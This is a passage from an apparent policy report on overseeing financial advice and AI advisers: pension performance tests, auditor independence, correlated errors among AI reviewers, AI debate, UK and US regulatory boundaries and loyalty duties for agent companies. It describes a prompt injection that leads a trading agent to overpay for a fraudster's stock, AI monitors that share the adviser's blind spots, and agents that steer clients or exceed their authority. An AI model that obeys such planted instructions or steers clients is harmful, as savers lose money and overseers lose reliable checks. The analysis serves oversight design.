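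The pension saver described earlier needed about a century of results to detect a loss of 1 point a year. APRA can act after ten years partly because its benchmark copies the fund's own mix of assets, which makes the yearly gap between the two vary less, and partly because APRA tolerates more errors than the usual statistical test allows. If the yearly gap has a standard deviation of 2 points, the ten-year average has a standard error of 2/√10, or 0.63 points. About 21% of funds that truly match their benchmarks would then fail by chance, and the same share of funds that are truly 1 point behind would pass.

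A pass does not mean that the fund's plan is good. ASIC's *Review of trustee communications about the MySuper performance test* (2022) points out that the test does not assess whether a fund has chosen the right mix of assets. A fund that kept young workers' pensions mostly in cash and bonds could pass every year by closely following the cash and bond indices.

### What happened to fees and members' money

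In 2021, 13 of 76 default superannuation products failed the annual performance test run by the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA). Five failed in 2022, one in 2023, and none in 2024 or 2025. In 2026, one of 50 failed, and it held A$6.4 billion in 66,500 accounts, according to APRA's *2026 annual superannuation performance test* (2026).

The letters had a limited effect. APRA (2021) reported that members had closed fewer than 68,000 of the one million accounts in the failed products by November 2021. The closed accounts made up 7% of the accounts but only 4.2% of the money, so the people who left tended to have smaller balances. Treasury's *Annual Superannuation Performance Test* (2024) puts the fall in accounts at around 10% in the five months after each test.

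Some funds also played down the bad news. ASIC found one that described its failed product as "top rated" and displayed a five-star award without mentioning the failure. Others highlighted their returns over the past year, when nearly every fund had done well. ASIC obtained corrections, but a member who had received the official letter could easily have found the fund's marketing more reassuring.

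The test had a much larger effect on the funds. By early 2024, 14 default products had failed at least once, and Treasury reports that 13 of them had left the market or planned to. Mergers moved more than 800,000 accounts to better-performing funds, so most of these members got a better fund without having to act on the letter. Some of the mergers were planned before the test, but ASIC had no doubt that measures like the test were driving more of them.

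According to APRA's *2023 Performance Test* (2023), the seven default products that left the market in the year to June 2023 had trailed their investment benchmarks by an average of 0.38 percentage points a year, while those that remained had beaten theirs by 0.36. If both gaps continued, a member with A$50,000 who moved from an average product in the first group to one in the second would gain about A$370 a year. This is only a rough estimate, because past gaps often shrink and the two groups had different benchmarks.

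Moloney and Coates (2024), in *The superannuation performance test is performing*, calculate that fees also fell. By June 2022, members of the products that failed in 2021 were paying at least 20% less than before the government announced the test, a saving of more than A$100 million. The threat of closure very likely contributed, but this comparison cannot show by how much. The rules for disclosing fees changed during the same period, and APRA notes that default products' administration fees had already been falling for several years because of competition and mergers.

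The test protects some members less well than others. A ban on new members does not protect people already in a product. Super Review, an Australian trade publication, reports an industry body's complaint that one default product kept about a third of its members after failing three times. Results are worse among products sold through investment platforms, where 11 of 141 failed in 2026 (APRA, 2026). Five of the 11 had failed at least twice in a row.

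Funds near the threshold can also pass by cutting the administration fee, because only the latest year's fee counts. The fund in the example could lower its fee from 0.40% to 0.35% and pass with −0.49 without any improvement in its investment performance. Morningstar found that the 2025 results of platform products were clustered just above the pass mark, partly because of fee rebates. Gaming the test this way is fairly harmless because members keep the rebate, but a fund could withdraw it later.

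### Funds that stay close to the benchmark

The main criticism of the test is that it encourages funds to copy their benchmarks. By the arithmetic above, a fund with average results fails about 21% of the time if its yearly gap has a standard deviation of 2 points, but less than 0.1% of the time if it follows its benchmark closely enough to reduce that to half a point. Conexus Institute (2023), an Australian pension research body, argues that funds are rational to make very sure of passing because failure has such severe consequences.

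Funds that copy the benchmark may avoid investments that no index represents well. ASFA's *Strengthening the Superannuation Performance Test* (2026), a submission by the funds' industry association, lists hospitals, housing, energy projects and young companies as examples. A fund might avoid a housing project that it expects to earn a steady return, because the test would compare the project with a property index that has returned more.

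But ASFA also says that the test alone is not causing funds to avoid a large amount of such investment. This is fairly convincing because it comes from the industry that wants the test relaxed. In 2024 Treasury had described the evidence that funds copy their benchmarks as anecdotal.

Returns don't settle whether the test has made funds more timid. Ruthbah and Shankar (2026), in *Performance of Super Funds in Australia*, compared default products with passive portfolios of listed investments that had similar exposures. Over the ten years to June 2026, 14 of 19 products outperformed, and the average lead across all 19 was 0.64 percentage points a year. Over the last five years, roughly as long as the test has existed, the average lead across 24 products was 0.24 points. One would expect a smaller lead if the test had this effect, but the researchers attribute the recent fall in the five-year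 figure to the strong rebound after the pandemic dropping out of the period.

This trade-off may be worthwhile for a client who cannot judge a fund. If every fund copied a cheap index, she might miss out on a fraction of a percentage point a year, whereas the Canadian clients described earlier trailed their benchmark by about 3 points. People who would have found a good fund anyway lose more.

In May 2026 the Australian government proposed several changes to its pension test. One would let funds measure hard-to-compare investments against inflation plus a fixed margin, and ASFA supports capping these investments at 5% of the portfolio to limit gaming. Another would compare a product's whole return with that of an equally volatile, simple mix of assets, which could expose a poor investment plan as well as poor execution. A third could extend the test to as many as 7,500 more products. The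 consultation closed in June, and in late August the government was still considering its options.

A test like this would be harder to apply to AI advisers. APRA normally passes any product with less than seven years of results, and companies replace their AI models far more often than that. A model would be out of use before a reviewer had ten years of returns from its advice. Reviewers would have to test the advice before clients follow it, for example by checking how much the recommendation changes when an answer about risk changes, as the suitability audits did.

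### How Sweden came to select its pension funds

Ten-year results are also a poor defence against fraud. Sweden's premium pension, where fund companies drew savers away from the default, receives 2.5% of workers' earnings. The state at first let almost any licensed fund company take part, and savers could eventually choose from more than 800 funds.

One of the companies was Allra, which the Swedish Pensions Agency expelled in 2017 after its dealings with savers' money came under suspicion. A court acquitted Allra's executives in 2020, but an appeal court convicted its former chief executive in 2021. If two courts could disagree after hearing the evidence, an ordinary saver had no realistic chance of spotting the problem from a list of funds.

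Sweden first tightened the conditions for funds to join the system, and many left. In 2022 it created a state agency to select the funds on offer through competitive tenders and monitor them afterwards. Savers can still choose, but only among funds that the agency examined before they were offered. Australia, by contrast, tests funds after they have years of results.

Selection gives the state a lot of power. An agency may favour large, familiar companies, and its mistakes affect everyone who relies on its list. Moloney and Coates still want Australia to use a similar approach for default funds. Under a proposal from the Productivity Commission, independent experts would choose a short list of the best funds for people entering the workforce, and everyone could still choose a different fund.

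### Who pays the reviewer

Unlike APRA and the Swedish agency, private reviewers often depend on the approval of the companies they review, because those companies choose and pay them. A reviewer who reports too many problems may lose the client to one who reports fewer.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy on industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law required these plants to have private auditors measure their pollution. The experiment covered 473 plants in two heavily polluted regions and lasted two years. In the control group, plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233 plants, the researchers changed four things:

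1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, which was high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency revisited a random sample of the plants, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports, as 3ie, an organisation that funds such evaluations, describes.

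Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. With the changes, they reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants passed with false readings. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

The 233 plants received the first three changes together, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. A regulator who copied only the central payment might get a much weaker result. The changes plausibly support each other, since random assignment leaves an auditor with nothing to gain by pleasing a plant, while repeat visits guard against a lazy auditor inventing the readings.

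Even a few repeat visits can strongly deter auditors from falsifying reports. Suppose an auditor falsifies 20 reports and the agency rechecks a random 10% of all reports. The chance that it misses all 20 is about 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the agency has an 88% chance of catching the auditor at least once.

A regulator could copy this arrangement for AI advisers. Companies would pay into a pool, the regulator would assign each one a reviewer at random, and a second reviewer would repeat some of the tests. Repeating a test on a chatbot costs far less than revisiting a factory. But pension advice is harder to check than pollution, because no instrument can measure its quality and two honest experts may disagree. The reviewers would do best to begin with things they can verify, such as whether the chatbot states fees correctly or recommends more expensive funds when its owner earns commission on them.

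The company could also give the reviewer a better-behaved version of the model than its clients get. Reviewers could avoid this by signing up under ordinary names, like the shoppers who visited Indian insurance agents.

### Advisers who expect a second opinion

A client can ask another adviser instead of relying on an official reviewer. Mentioning a rival sometimes helped the Indian shoppers a little, but an adviser who expects a second opinion may behave worse.

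*Conflicted advice and second opinions* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2015) reports four experiments on advisers with conflicts of interest. Advisers who knew that a second opinion was available gave more biased advice and thought more about maximising their own profit. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2015), one result was that advisers were 56% more likely to give biased advice if they knew that the client would get a second opinion. The advisers apparently felt less responsible for clients who could get advice elsewhere, an effect similar to moral licensing.

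Advisers became even more biased when they knew the second opinion was poor, and less biased when they knew it was good and easy to get. Second opinions therefore help most when advisers expect them to expose bad advice, which is also when the client could most safely rely on the second adviser alone.

It is not clear whether language models react the same way. A model has no income to protect, but it learned from human writing and may have instructions to sell. A reviewer could test this by giving a model the same saver's details twice, adding in one version that the saver will show the answer to another adviser.

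### A second AI as reviewer

The cheapest second opinion comes from another AI system. A company could have a second model check every recommendation before the client sees it, and a client could paste one chatbot's answer into another. How much this helps depends on how often the two make the same mistakes.

Suppose an AI adviser gives 1,000 recommendations and 10% of them, or 100, are wrong. A reviewer that misses 20% of errors, independently of the adviser, lets 20 through, or 2% of all recommendations. Now suppose the reviewer shares 60% of the adviser's errors, perhaps because both learned the same outdated tax rule. It misses all 60 of those and 20% of the other 40, which is another 8. That makes 68, or 6.8% of all recommendations. In general, the share of recommendations that are wrong and get through is

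e × (s + (1 − s) × m)

where e is the adviser's error rate, s is the share of those errors that the reviewer also makes, and m is the share of the remaining errors that it misses.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind barely helps, because none of them can see the shared errors.

| Number of AI reviewers | Errors that get through per 1,000, if reviewers are independent | Errors that get through per 1,000, if all share the same 60% |
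|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 68 |
| 2 | 4 | 62 |
| 3 | 1 | 60 |

Reviewers also reject good advice. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of the 900 sound recommendations, it raises 90 false alarms. An independent reviewer would also catch 80 real errors, so almost half of its rejections would be right. The reviewer with shared errors would catch only 32, so about three in four of its rejections would be wrong. A company that noticed this might start ignoring the reviewer.

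The 60% in the example is an assumption, but there is good evidence that models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. This 60% measures something different from the 60% in the example, because it excludes questions that only one model got wrong.

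Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also had models grade each other. The graders gave weaker models too much credit, especially those from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it themselves. A company that uses its own model to review its own adviser has therefore chosen a reviewer that depends on the company and is particularly likely to repeat the adviser's mistakes.

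More recent work suggests that the problem persists. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have a correlation r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. These ten are therefore equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. Even if a company added more judges with the same correlation, the total would never exceed the equivalent of 1/0.21, or about 4.8, independent judges.

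If the adviser is wrong in 10% of cases, the reviewer is wrong in 20%, and their errors have the same correlation of 0.21, both are wrong in about 4.5% of cases. That is more than twice the 2% for an independent reviewer, but well below the 6.8% in the example. The judges in the study were not checking pension advice, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

Using a different type of AI may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models built for making such decisions and found that both kinds tended to go wrong in the same places. More capable versions from each company also tended to go wrong there.

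Searching for contradictions also has a limit. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that it cannot find an error that models share and apply consistently. If one model recommends a transfer and another advises against it, at least one must be wrong, and a human can investigate. But if two chatbots both overstate a saver's tax allowance by £5,000, they will agree, and she will probably feel more confident than if she had asked only one.

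### Letting two AI systems argue

Another approach is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides, such as moving a pension or leaving it alone, and let the client decide. The client may not know that a transfer would mean giving up a guaranteed income, but the system arguing against it has a strong incentive to mention this. She then has to judge an argument, which may be easier than working out what to ask.

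Experiments with non-experts are fairly encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Judges who were very confident after the debate were more likely to be right. On related topics the rise was smaller, from 50.6% to 58.4%, and could easily be due to chance. After the debate, people were still wrong about four times in ten, which is a lot for a decision about a pension.

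An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), tested people with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19. It compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer only half of the time, like an adviser whose interests may or may not match the client's. With debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time. AI judges given the profiles and beliefs of particular people were right 78.5% of the time, so clients might do better if an AI decided who won the debate.

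The evidence on AI judges is mixed. The 2026 experiment found that debate did not help weaker models, while *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that it did when the judge's task was to score answers for training. The latter also cites research in which debate worked better than other methods of supervision, but every method worked less well as the supervised system became stronger. Savers will probably face this problem more often, since AI advisers keep improving and most people's financial knowledge does not.

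None of these experiments involved a pension or an adviser with something to sell. Two debaters from one company might both avoid mentioning a rival's cheaper product. If they share a mistaken belief about tax, neither will challenge it.

Ordinary software can do some checks without a model's judgement, such as looking up a fund's current charge, applying this year's tax rules and confirming that an order went to the right fund. For checks that need a model's judgement, Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the reviewer on a small set of trusted examples before relying on it. A regulator could collect 200 bad recommendations that human experts had found in an AI adviser's real conversations, mix them with good ones, and count how many of the bad ones the AI reviewer misses. If it misses 68%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, easily small enough to distinguish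 it from a reviewer that misses 20%. The bad recommendations would have to come from the adviser's real mistakes, because a model asked to invent some would be unlikely to include the ones it cannot recognise.

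## Chatbots and trading agents outside financial regulation

A regulator can send reviewers to test an AI adviser only if it has power over the company that runs the adviser. Britain's FCA says general-purpose chatbots are outside its remit, even when people ask them where to invest a pension. If that is right, the companies that run them do not have to follow the suitability rules, and users cannot complain to the financial ombudsman. Some of these tools can now read people's bank data and trade in their brokerage accounts.

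### Agents connected to bank and brokerage accounts

In 2026 the American brokers Robinhood and Public let customers connect AI agents to their accounts. A connection of this kind typically works as follows:

1. The client logs in on the broker's own website, so the agent never sees her password.
2. She chooses what the agent may do, such as read her holdings or place orders.
3. The broker gives the agent a digital key that works only for those actions.
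4. The agent sends orders with the key, and the broker carries them out until she cancels it.

An agent that can only read a customer's account might leak her data, but it can't lose her money unless she acts on its advice. An agent that can trade might lose her money while she is asleep, even if it has no permission to withdraw any. For example, a fraudster who owns a rarely traded stock could hide instructions on a web page that the agent reads, telling it to buy that stock. If the agent then pays the fraudster $5,000 for shares worth $1,000, she loses $4,000 through an ordinary trade.

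She may struggle to hold anyone responsible. The AI company supplied the model that chose the share, the broker carried out the order, and she gave the agent access to her account. Brokers' contracts generally make customers responsible for orders placed using access they have granted, and brokers do not usually check whether a customer's own order suits her. In Britain, a person who makes a living by recommending shares to clients and placing the orders normally needs permission from the FCA.

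Other services connect chatbots to financial records. In November 2025 Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, agreed to offer its services inside ChatGPT. In Britain, a business that collects bank account information on customers' behalf must register with the FCA or get its authorisation. Those rules cover access to the data but not the quality of any advice a chatbot gives after reading it.

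Agents that make payments are already common in China. According to Mills, Alipay handled 120 million transactions started by AI agents in one week in February 2026. A train ticket bought by an agent is much easier to check than a pension managed by one, because the passenger soon finds out if the ticket is wrong.

### The same advice from an adviser and a chatbot

The regulatory perimeter is the legal boundary between activities that need a financial regulator's authorisation and those that do not. In Britain, the Treasury decides which activities are inside it, and the FCA can recommend changes. A company needs authorisation if it carries on one of these activities "by way of business", which Mills explains as meaning continuously and for commercial purposes. The rules do not depend on the technology used, so a bank that gives advice through a chatbot must follow the same rules as one whose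 staff give it.

The pension saver might hear three kinds of statement:

- "An index fund holds all the shares in a market." This is information, and anyone may give it.
- "People your age often hold more shares than bonds." This is general guidance and usually needs no authorisation, because it names no particular investment.
- "Move your £100,000 into this fund." A human adviser who says this for a living is giving regulated advice.

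A general-purpose chatbot can also make the third statement after asking the saver about her age, debts and plans. But the FCA's published position is that people who use such a chatbot are not receiving regulated advice. Tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within the FCA's remit, according to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*. On this view, two companies could give the saver identical advice but owe her very different duties if only one of them built its tool to give financial advice.

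The difference matters most when the advice turns out to be bad.

| If the pension advice was bad | Authorised adviser | General-purpose chatbot, on the FCA's view |
|---|---|---|
| Free independent complaints service | Financial Ombudsman Service | None |
| Compensation if the company has failed | Financial Services Compensation Scheme may pay | None |
| Action for many clients at once | The FCA can set up a redress scheme | The FCA cannot use its redress schemes |
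| Court claim | Possible | Possible under contract or consumer law |

The last row offers the saver less than it appears to. To win in court, she would probably have to show that the chatbot company broke its contract or failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused her loss. She would not know she had a claim until an expert told her the advice was bad. She could not sue the model, because AI systems have no legal personality in Britain. Mills cites the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, as saying that consumer law may help but that its effectiveness depends on the context.

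In the British Steel cases, the FCA could make firms review their advice even when clients had not complained, because the firms were authorised. If a chatbot gave the same poor advice to 7,000 people, no regulator would have an equivalent power to make its owner review the conversations.

The boundary also leaves regulated firms at a disadvantage. Only about 9% of British consumers get traditional financial advice. To help more people, Britain has introduced targeted support, which lets firms make recommendations to groups of people with something in common, such as savers who hold a lot of cash. But a chatbot can use everything a saver tells it about herself. Mills reports that firms complain they cannot offer similar personal help while companies outside the boundary can.

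### What people think protects them

Many people do not know where the boundary lies. For the review, Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 people with everyday bank accounts in April 2026. It used quotas to match the population on age, income-related factors such as housing, and confidence online.

According to Mills, 26% of respondents said they trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that only 40% correctly said that someone who got advice on investment options from such a tool would have no formal route to recourse. Some of the other 60% may not have known the answer, rather than believing they were protected.

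One in five people in the survey were open to an AI that acts by itself, which the FCA puts at 11 million adults. People often say they would use a product and then never do, so this is weak evidence of how many will let one handle their money. Demand was strongest for debt advice, pensions and investments, where choices feel complex or the stakes are high, and where clients find it hardest to check the result.

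The FCA ran a separate survey on 24 July of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. International Adviser reports these results:

| Belief or attitude | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrongly thought AI-generated financial information was regulated | 44% |
| Expected compensation from the ombudsman or compensation scheme if AI advice went wrong | 32% |
| Were happy to make an investment decision based only on AI output | 38% |
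| Recognised that AI can give inaccurate information | 73% |
| Understood the need to check the sources an AI refers to | 86% |

With 666 people, the margin of error on the 44% is about 4 percentage points either way. If the last row and the 38% both cover the whole sample, at least 24% of respondents understood that they should check the sources but were happy to rely on the AI alone. Evidently, people who know they should check do not always do so. Checking sources would not always help the pension saver either, because a chatbot can quote a fund's documents accurately and still recommend the wrong fund.

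### Proposals for the perimeter and for agents

Mills, an FCA executive director, published his review on 6 July 2026 after receiving 140 written submissions. It concludes that Britain's regulatory framework is sound overall, but that the perimeter, the boundary between regulated and unregulated activities, comes under strain once AI makes personal recommendations. The Consumer Duty, which requires authorised firms to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers, works until AI begins preparing and carrying out transactions.

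The first of his seven recommendations is that the FCA review general-purpose language models outside the perimeter within three to six months, by 6 January 2027 at the latest. The FCA would study how people use the models for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm could result. Lawyers would examine how the rules on advice, arranging deals and promoting investments apply to a continuous conversation. The FCA would then change its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or leave things as they are.

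The Treasury could move the perimeter without requiring every chatbot company to be authorised as a financial adviser, by using the Designated Activities Regime to bring a specific activity under FCA rules. For example, it could designate the recommendation of particular investments by AI, and the FCA could then require companies to test those recommendations and keep records. Mills also suggests that the FCA ask for direct powers under this regime and under the consumer law that the competition authority now enforces.

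He is particularly concerned about how chatbot companies will make money. They might charge for subscriptions, take referral fees, sell prominent places in answers or send customers to preferred firms. A company could build a large business on such payments before regulators decide whether it needs a licence. Early rules would have an advantage because companies that already depend on commission have more reason to resist a ban.

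A second set of proposals concerns agents that act for clients. Mills wants the FCA to lead work on a trusted framework that settles how an agent proves its identity, who authorised it and who is liable when it goes wrong. A client would give the agent a limited mandate, which she could cancel at any time, instead of approving each payment. Existing payment rules mostly assume that a person approves each transaction. If an agent stays within its mandate but pays for the wrong thing, it is not obvious whether the client authorised the payment, and if she did, a bank may refuse to refund it.

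The agent would also need accurate information about her goals, her finances, the market, and the results of its actions. Mills warns that an agent with the wrong goals will "pursue the wrong objective competently". A complete record would show that the agent had followed its mandate, but not whether she had understood the mandate when she agreed to it.

His last recommendation is a trusted AI service, run in the public interest, to give people financial guidance and help them manage money. Such a service could operate without commissions or any incentive to encourage trading, which would remove one cause of bad advice. It could still make mistakes, and the German trial of free, unbiased advice suggests that many of the people who need it most would not use it. It may have the best chance of reaching people through the chatbots they already use.

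The finance industry mostly welcomed the Mills Review. PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and advisers, supported reconsidering the regulatory perimeter, partly so that regulated firms could compete on equal terms, according to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. Its members compete with chatbots, so their complaint is fair but also serves their commercial interests. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, a behavioural finance company, said that "a plausible-sounding chatbot" for everyone would not close the advice gap unless it understood the client.

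### The FCA's case against new legislation

The FCA gave its main response in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026), a speech by its chief data, information and intelligence officer on 19 October. EconoTimes reports that the regulator is building six of the seven recommendations into existing work, but does not identify the other one. Rusu asked providers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" when their tools generate financial information or advice, but the FCA set no deadline.

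She also said that the FCA would work with leading AI companies, industry and other regulators on a framework for agents' identity, authority and accountability, but again gave no deadline. She thought reports of major incidents should include significant AI failures and near misses. Reports of near misses could be especially useful when clients can't judge the advice, because a company may notice that its agent almost bought the wrong fund even if the client would never have known.

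Rusu said the FCA's answer on the regulatory perimeter was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clear, as Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) reports. Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI. She called this the "appropriate proportionate response", according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). For now, that leaves little room for the wider powers Mills suggested.

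One argument for this position is that a law about today's chatbots could be out of date before it took effect. More than 20 frontier models came out while Mills was working on his review. In the speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, FCA chief executive Rathi (2026) also says AI is evolving faster than traditional regulation. The FCA prefers broad duties that apply to any technology, and the respondents to Mills's consultation wanted clearer guidance on those duties rather than different ones.

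Requiring licences could also reduce access to financial help. A company that needed a licence might tell its chatbot to refuse all questions about pensions. Most people would not then hire a human adviser, so they would lose a source of help that, in the simulated lifetimes described earlier, moved people closer to what economists recommend. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) quotes Rusu as saying that the technology "can significantly widen access to financial tools and information".

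The argument from flexible rules works well for banks and licensed advisers, but much less well for chatbots. The Consumer Duty and the rules that make senior managers personally accountable apply only to firms the FCA regulates, so however flexible they are, they do not protect someone whose adviser the FCA does not regulate. The same is true of the examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), where the FCA reminds firms that they remain responsible for AI supplied by others but introduces no new requirements.

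That leaves disclaimers as the main protection for chatbot users. They may work better than the warnings about bias did in the experiments, because users can understand "you cannot take a complaint to the ombudsman" without calculating anything. The FCA could measure the effect by repeating its survey to see whether the 44% falls. But a saver who learns from the disclaimer that she would bear the loss still cannot tell whether the fund suits her, and she may have no affordable adviser to turn to instead.

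### Whether existing law already covers some chatbots

Some critics think the FCA does not need a new law because it could enforce the existing one. Fatchett (2026), of the law firm FS Legal Solicitors, argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the FCA's view of general-purpose chatbots "deserves serious scrutiny". Fatchett tested that view by asking several widely available models for specific financial advice, but acknowledges that there are "genuine legal complications".

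The wording of the law gives this argument some support. An unauthorised company can be giving regulated advice if it advises an investor on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. Since 2018 most authorised firms have faced a narrower test, under which only a personal recommendation counts. So an unauthorised company can still be giving regulated advice even if its chatbot's answer was not personal. If the saver describes her circumstances and the chatbot names a fund for her, the answer may meet the narrower test as well.

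A chatbot company could reply that it sells a general writing and research tool and is not in the business of investment advice. This argument is weaker if the company advertises help with investing, connects its chatbot to brokerage accounts or takes a fee when someone buys a fund. The company could also point to an exemption for publications and information services whose main purpose is not investment advice, which allows newspapers to print share tips. That exemption is harder to apply to a chatbot, because it tailors its answer to one person, while a newspaper prints the same tip for every reader.

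The tool's purpose therefore seems a reasonable starting point, but it is not enough on its own. A chatbot that mentions a fund once in a conversation about retirement is different from one that asks for a client's bank data, recommends a portfolio and offers to buy it. Mills wants the FCA to examine how the business test applies to general-purpose tools, which suggests that this is not settled.

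If the critics are right, these companies could be committing a criminal offence by carrying on a regulated activity without permission. The FCA could also ask a court to stop them and make them compensate people. But their clients would generally still be unable to use the ombudsman or the compensation scheme, which mainly deal with authorised firms. To give these clients the same redress as an adviser's clients, the government or the FCA would have to bring the companies into the regulatory system, not just show that they had broken the rules.

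### The American rules

The United States draws a similar line between general commentary and personal advice. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, but it exempts publishers of genuine newspapers and financial newsletters. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exemption to a newsletter publisher because he gave the same impersonal commentary to every subscriber. A chatbot's explanation of bonds looks much like that newsletter, but a portfolio it designs around one client's debts and retirement date looks more like the personal advice that Congress wanted to regulate.

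A broker's duties depend on who makes the recommendation. If a broker's own AI tool recommends a share to an ordinary customer, the broker must act in her best interest. If she connects an outside agent that chooses the share, the broker can argue that it made no recommendation and only carried out her order. American brokers must have controls that block certain erroneous orders and orders beyond a customer's credit limit. Those controls might stop an agent from buying 10,000 shares instead of 100, but they would let it buy an expensive fund that the customer can afford.

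American clients also have fewer places to take a complaint. They can usually bring a claim against a broker in arbitration run by FINRA, but an AI company that is not a FINRA member need not take part. The fund that protects customers when a broker fails replaces missing cash and securities up to a limit, and does not cover losses from bad advice.

In 2023 the SEC proposed stricter rules on conflicts of interest in the technology that brokers and advisers use. Firms would have had to identify when software used with investors put the firm's interests ahead of the investors', and then eliminate or neutralise the effect rather than merely disclose it. If a broker's model had steered clients towards frequent trading because trades earned the broker money, the broker would have had to change the model or otherwise remove the bias.

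The proposal covered any method that predicts or guides investment behaviour, and critics objected that this could include simple spreadsheets and calculators. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025, along with more than a dozen other proposed rules. A narrower definition might have answered the objection while keeping the requirement to remove harmful conflicts of interest. But even the original proposal applied only to brokers and investment advisers, so a general-purpose chatbot company that was neither could have kept steering clients as before.

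The SEC has since relied on its existing rules. Its examination priorities for the 2026 fiscal year, published in November 2025, included whether firms describe their AI accurately and supervise its use. The Ally and Zoe cases show that the SEC still acts against registered firms that mislead clients about automated services or conflicts of interest.

FINRA has also said that its rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. In its December 2025 annual oversight report, it warned that AI agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, or take steps that nobody can easily trace. A badly designed reward, it added, could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors. FINRA suggested that firms consider monitoring what agents can access, recording their actions and deciding when a human must step in.

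These are sensible precautions for agents that brokers run themselves. When a customer uses her own agent, the broker can see the orders but may not see the instructions, the conversation or the reasons behind them. The broker could stop an agent that trades 50 times a day, but would find it much harder to recognise one that moves a pension into the wrong fund in a single ordinary order.

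## A duty of loyalty for the companies behind AI agents

The company that runs an AI agent is better placed than a broker to know why the agent chose a fund, because it writes the agent's instructions and knows who pays the company. Several proposals would therefore give that company a duty of loyalty, a legal duty to put the client's interests first. Many human advisers already owe this duty, usually as part of a fiduciary duty. A fiduciary duty also includes a duty of care, which requires competent work.

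Lo, the finance professor who studied how models tailor their advice, thinks this matters more than whether the models know enough. He told CNBC in April 2026 that AI clearly has the financial expertise but not the fiduciary duty, according to PYMNTS's *MIT Expert Finds Limits in AI's Ability to Offer Financial Advice*. A human adviser who betrays a client can face fines, lawsuits and criminal charges. Lo said the duty "has no teeth" without such consequences.

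### The Stanford proposal

Three Stanford University researchers, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), make the most detailed argument for such a duty in *Designing Loyalty*. They start from the concern that companies can steer agents towards their own interests without users noticing. Their main example is Amazon's shopping agent, which recommends products and can buy them. Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs its own products against alternatives, or whether profit margins and advertisers affect the recommendations.

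The researchers think disclosing such conflicts helps somewhat, but not enough. Disclosure works only if the client has an alternative and the time, attention and skill to evaluate what she is told, and the disclosure experiments suggest that she often lacks these. An agent makes this worse because she may never see the options it rejected, and if she has let it act without asking her, it may move the money before she reads anything.

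They therefore want the law to govern what the agent does and to hold responsible both the companies that train the underlying model (developers) and those that offer the agent to users (deployers). A duty on the software would be useless because software is not a legal person and has no assets to compensate a client. Existing agency law, which covers people who act for others, probably would not bind the companies, because it requires the client to control whoever acts for her, and she does not control the company that built her agent. Congress or a regulator would have to create the duty.

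It would include at least four obligations:

1. Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
2. Do not steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
3. Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use.
4. Get the user's clear consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in finance.

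For the pension saver, the ban on steering matters most. Suppose her agent can choose between two funds that hold the same shares, one charging 0.2% a year and the other 1.5%, and the expensive fund pays the company behind the agent. Steering her £100,000 into the expensive fund would cost her about £1,300 more in the first year and would clearly break the rule. The consent requirement would have the same limits as the approval requests discussed earlier. The data rule would stop the company from using what it had learned about her debts to sell her a loan.

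The duty would apply only when an agent acts with authority the user has delegated, and only within that task. Genasci Smith and colleagues borrow this limit from American law on workplace pensions, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. They would begin with sectors such as finance and health care, where professionals already owe similar duties.

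The limit keeps the proposal modest, but it may leave out the most common case. A saver who asks a chatbot where to put her pension and then moves the money herself has arguably delegated nothing. The company would owe her loyalty if its agent placed the order, but perhaps not if its chatbot persuaded her to place it herself.

### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

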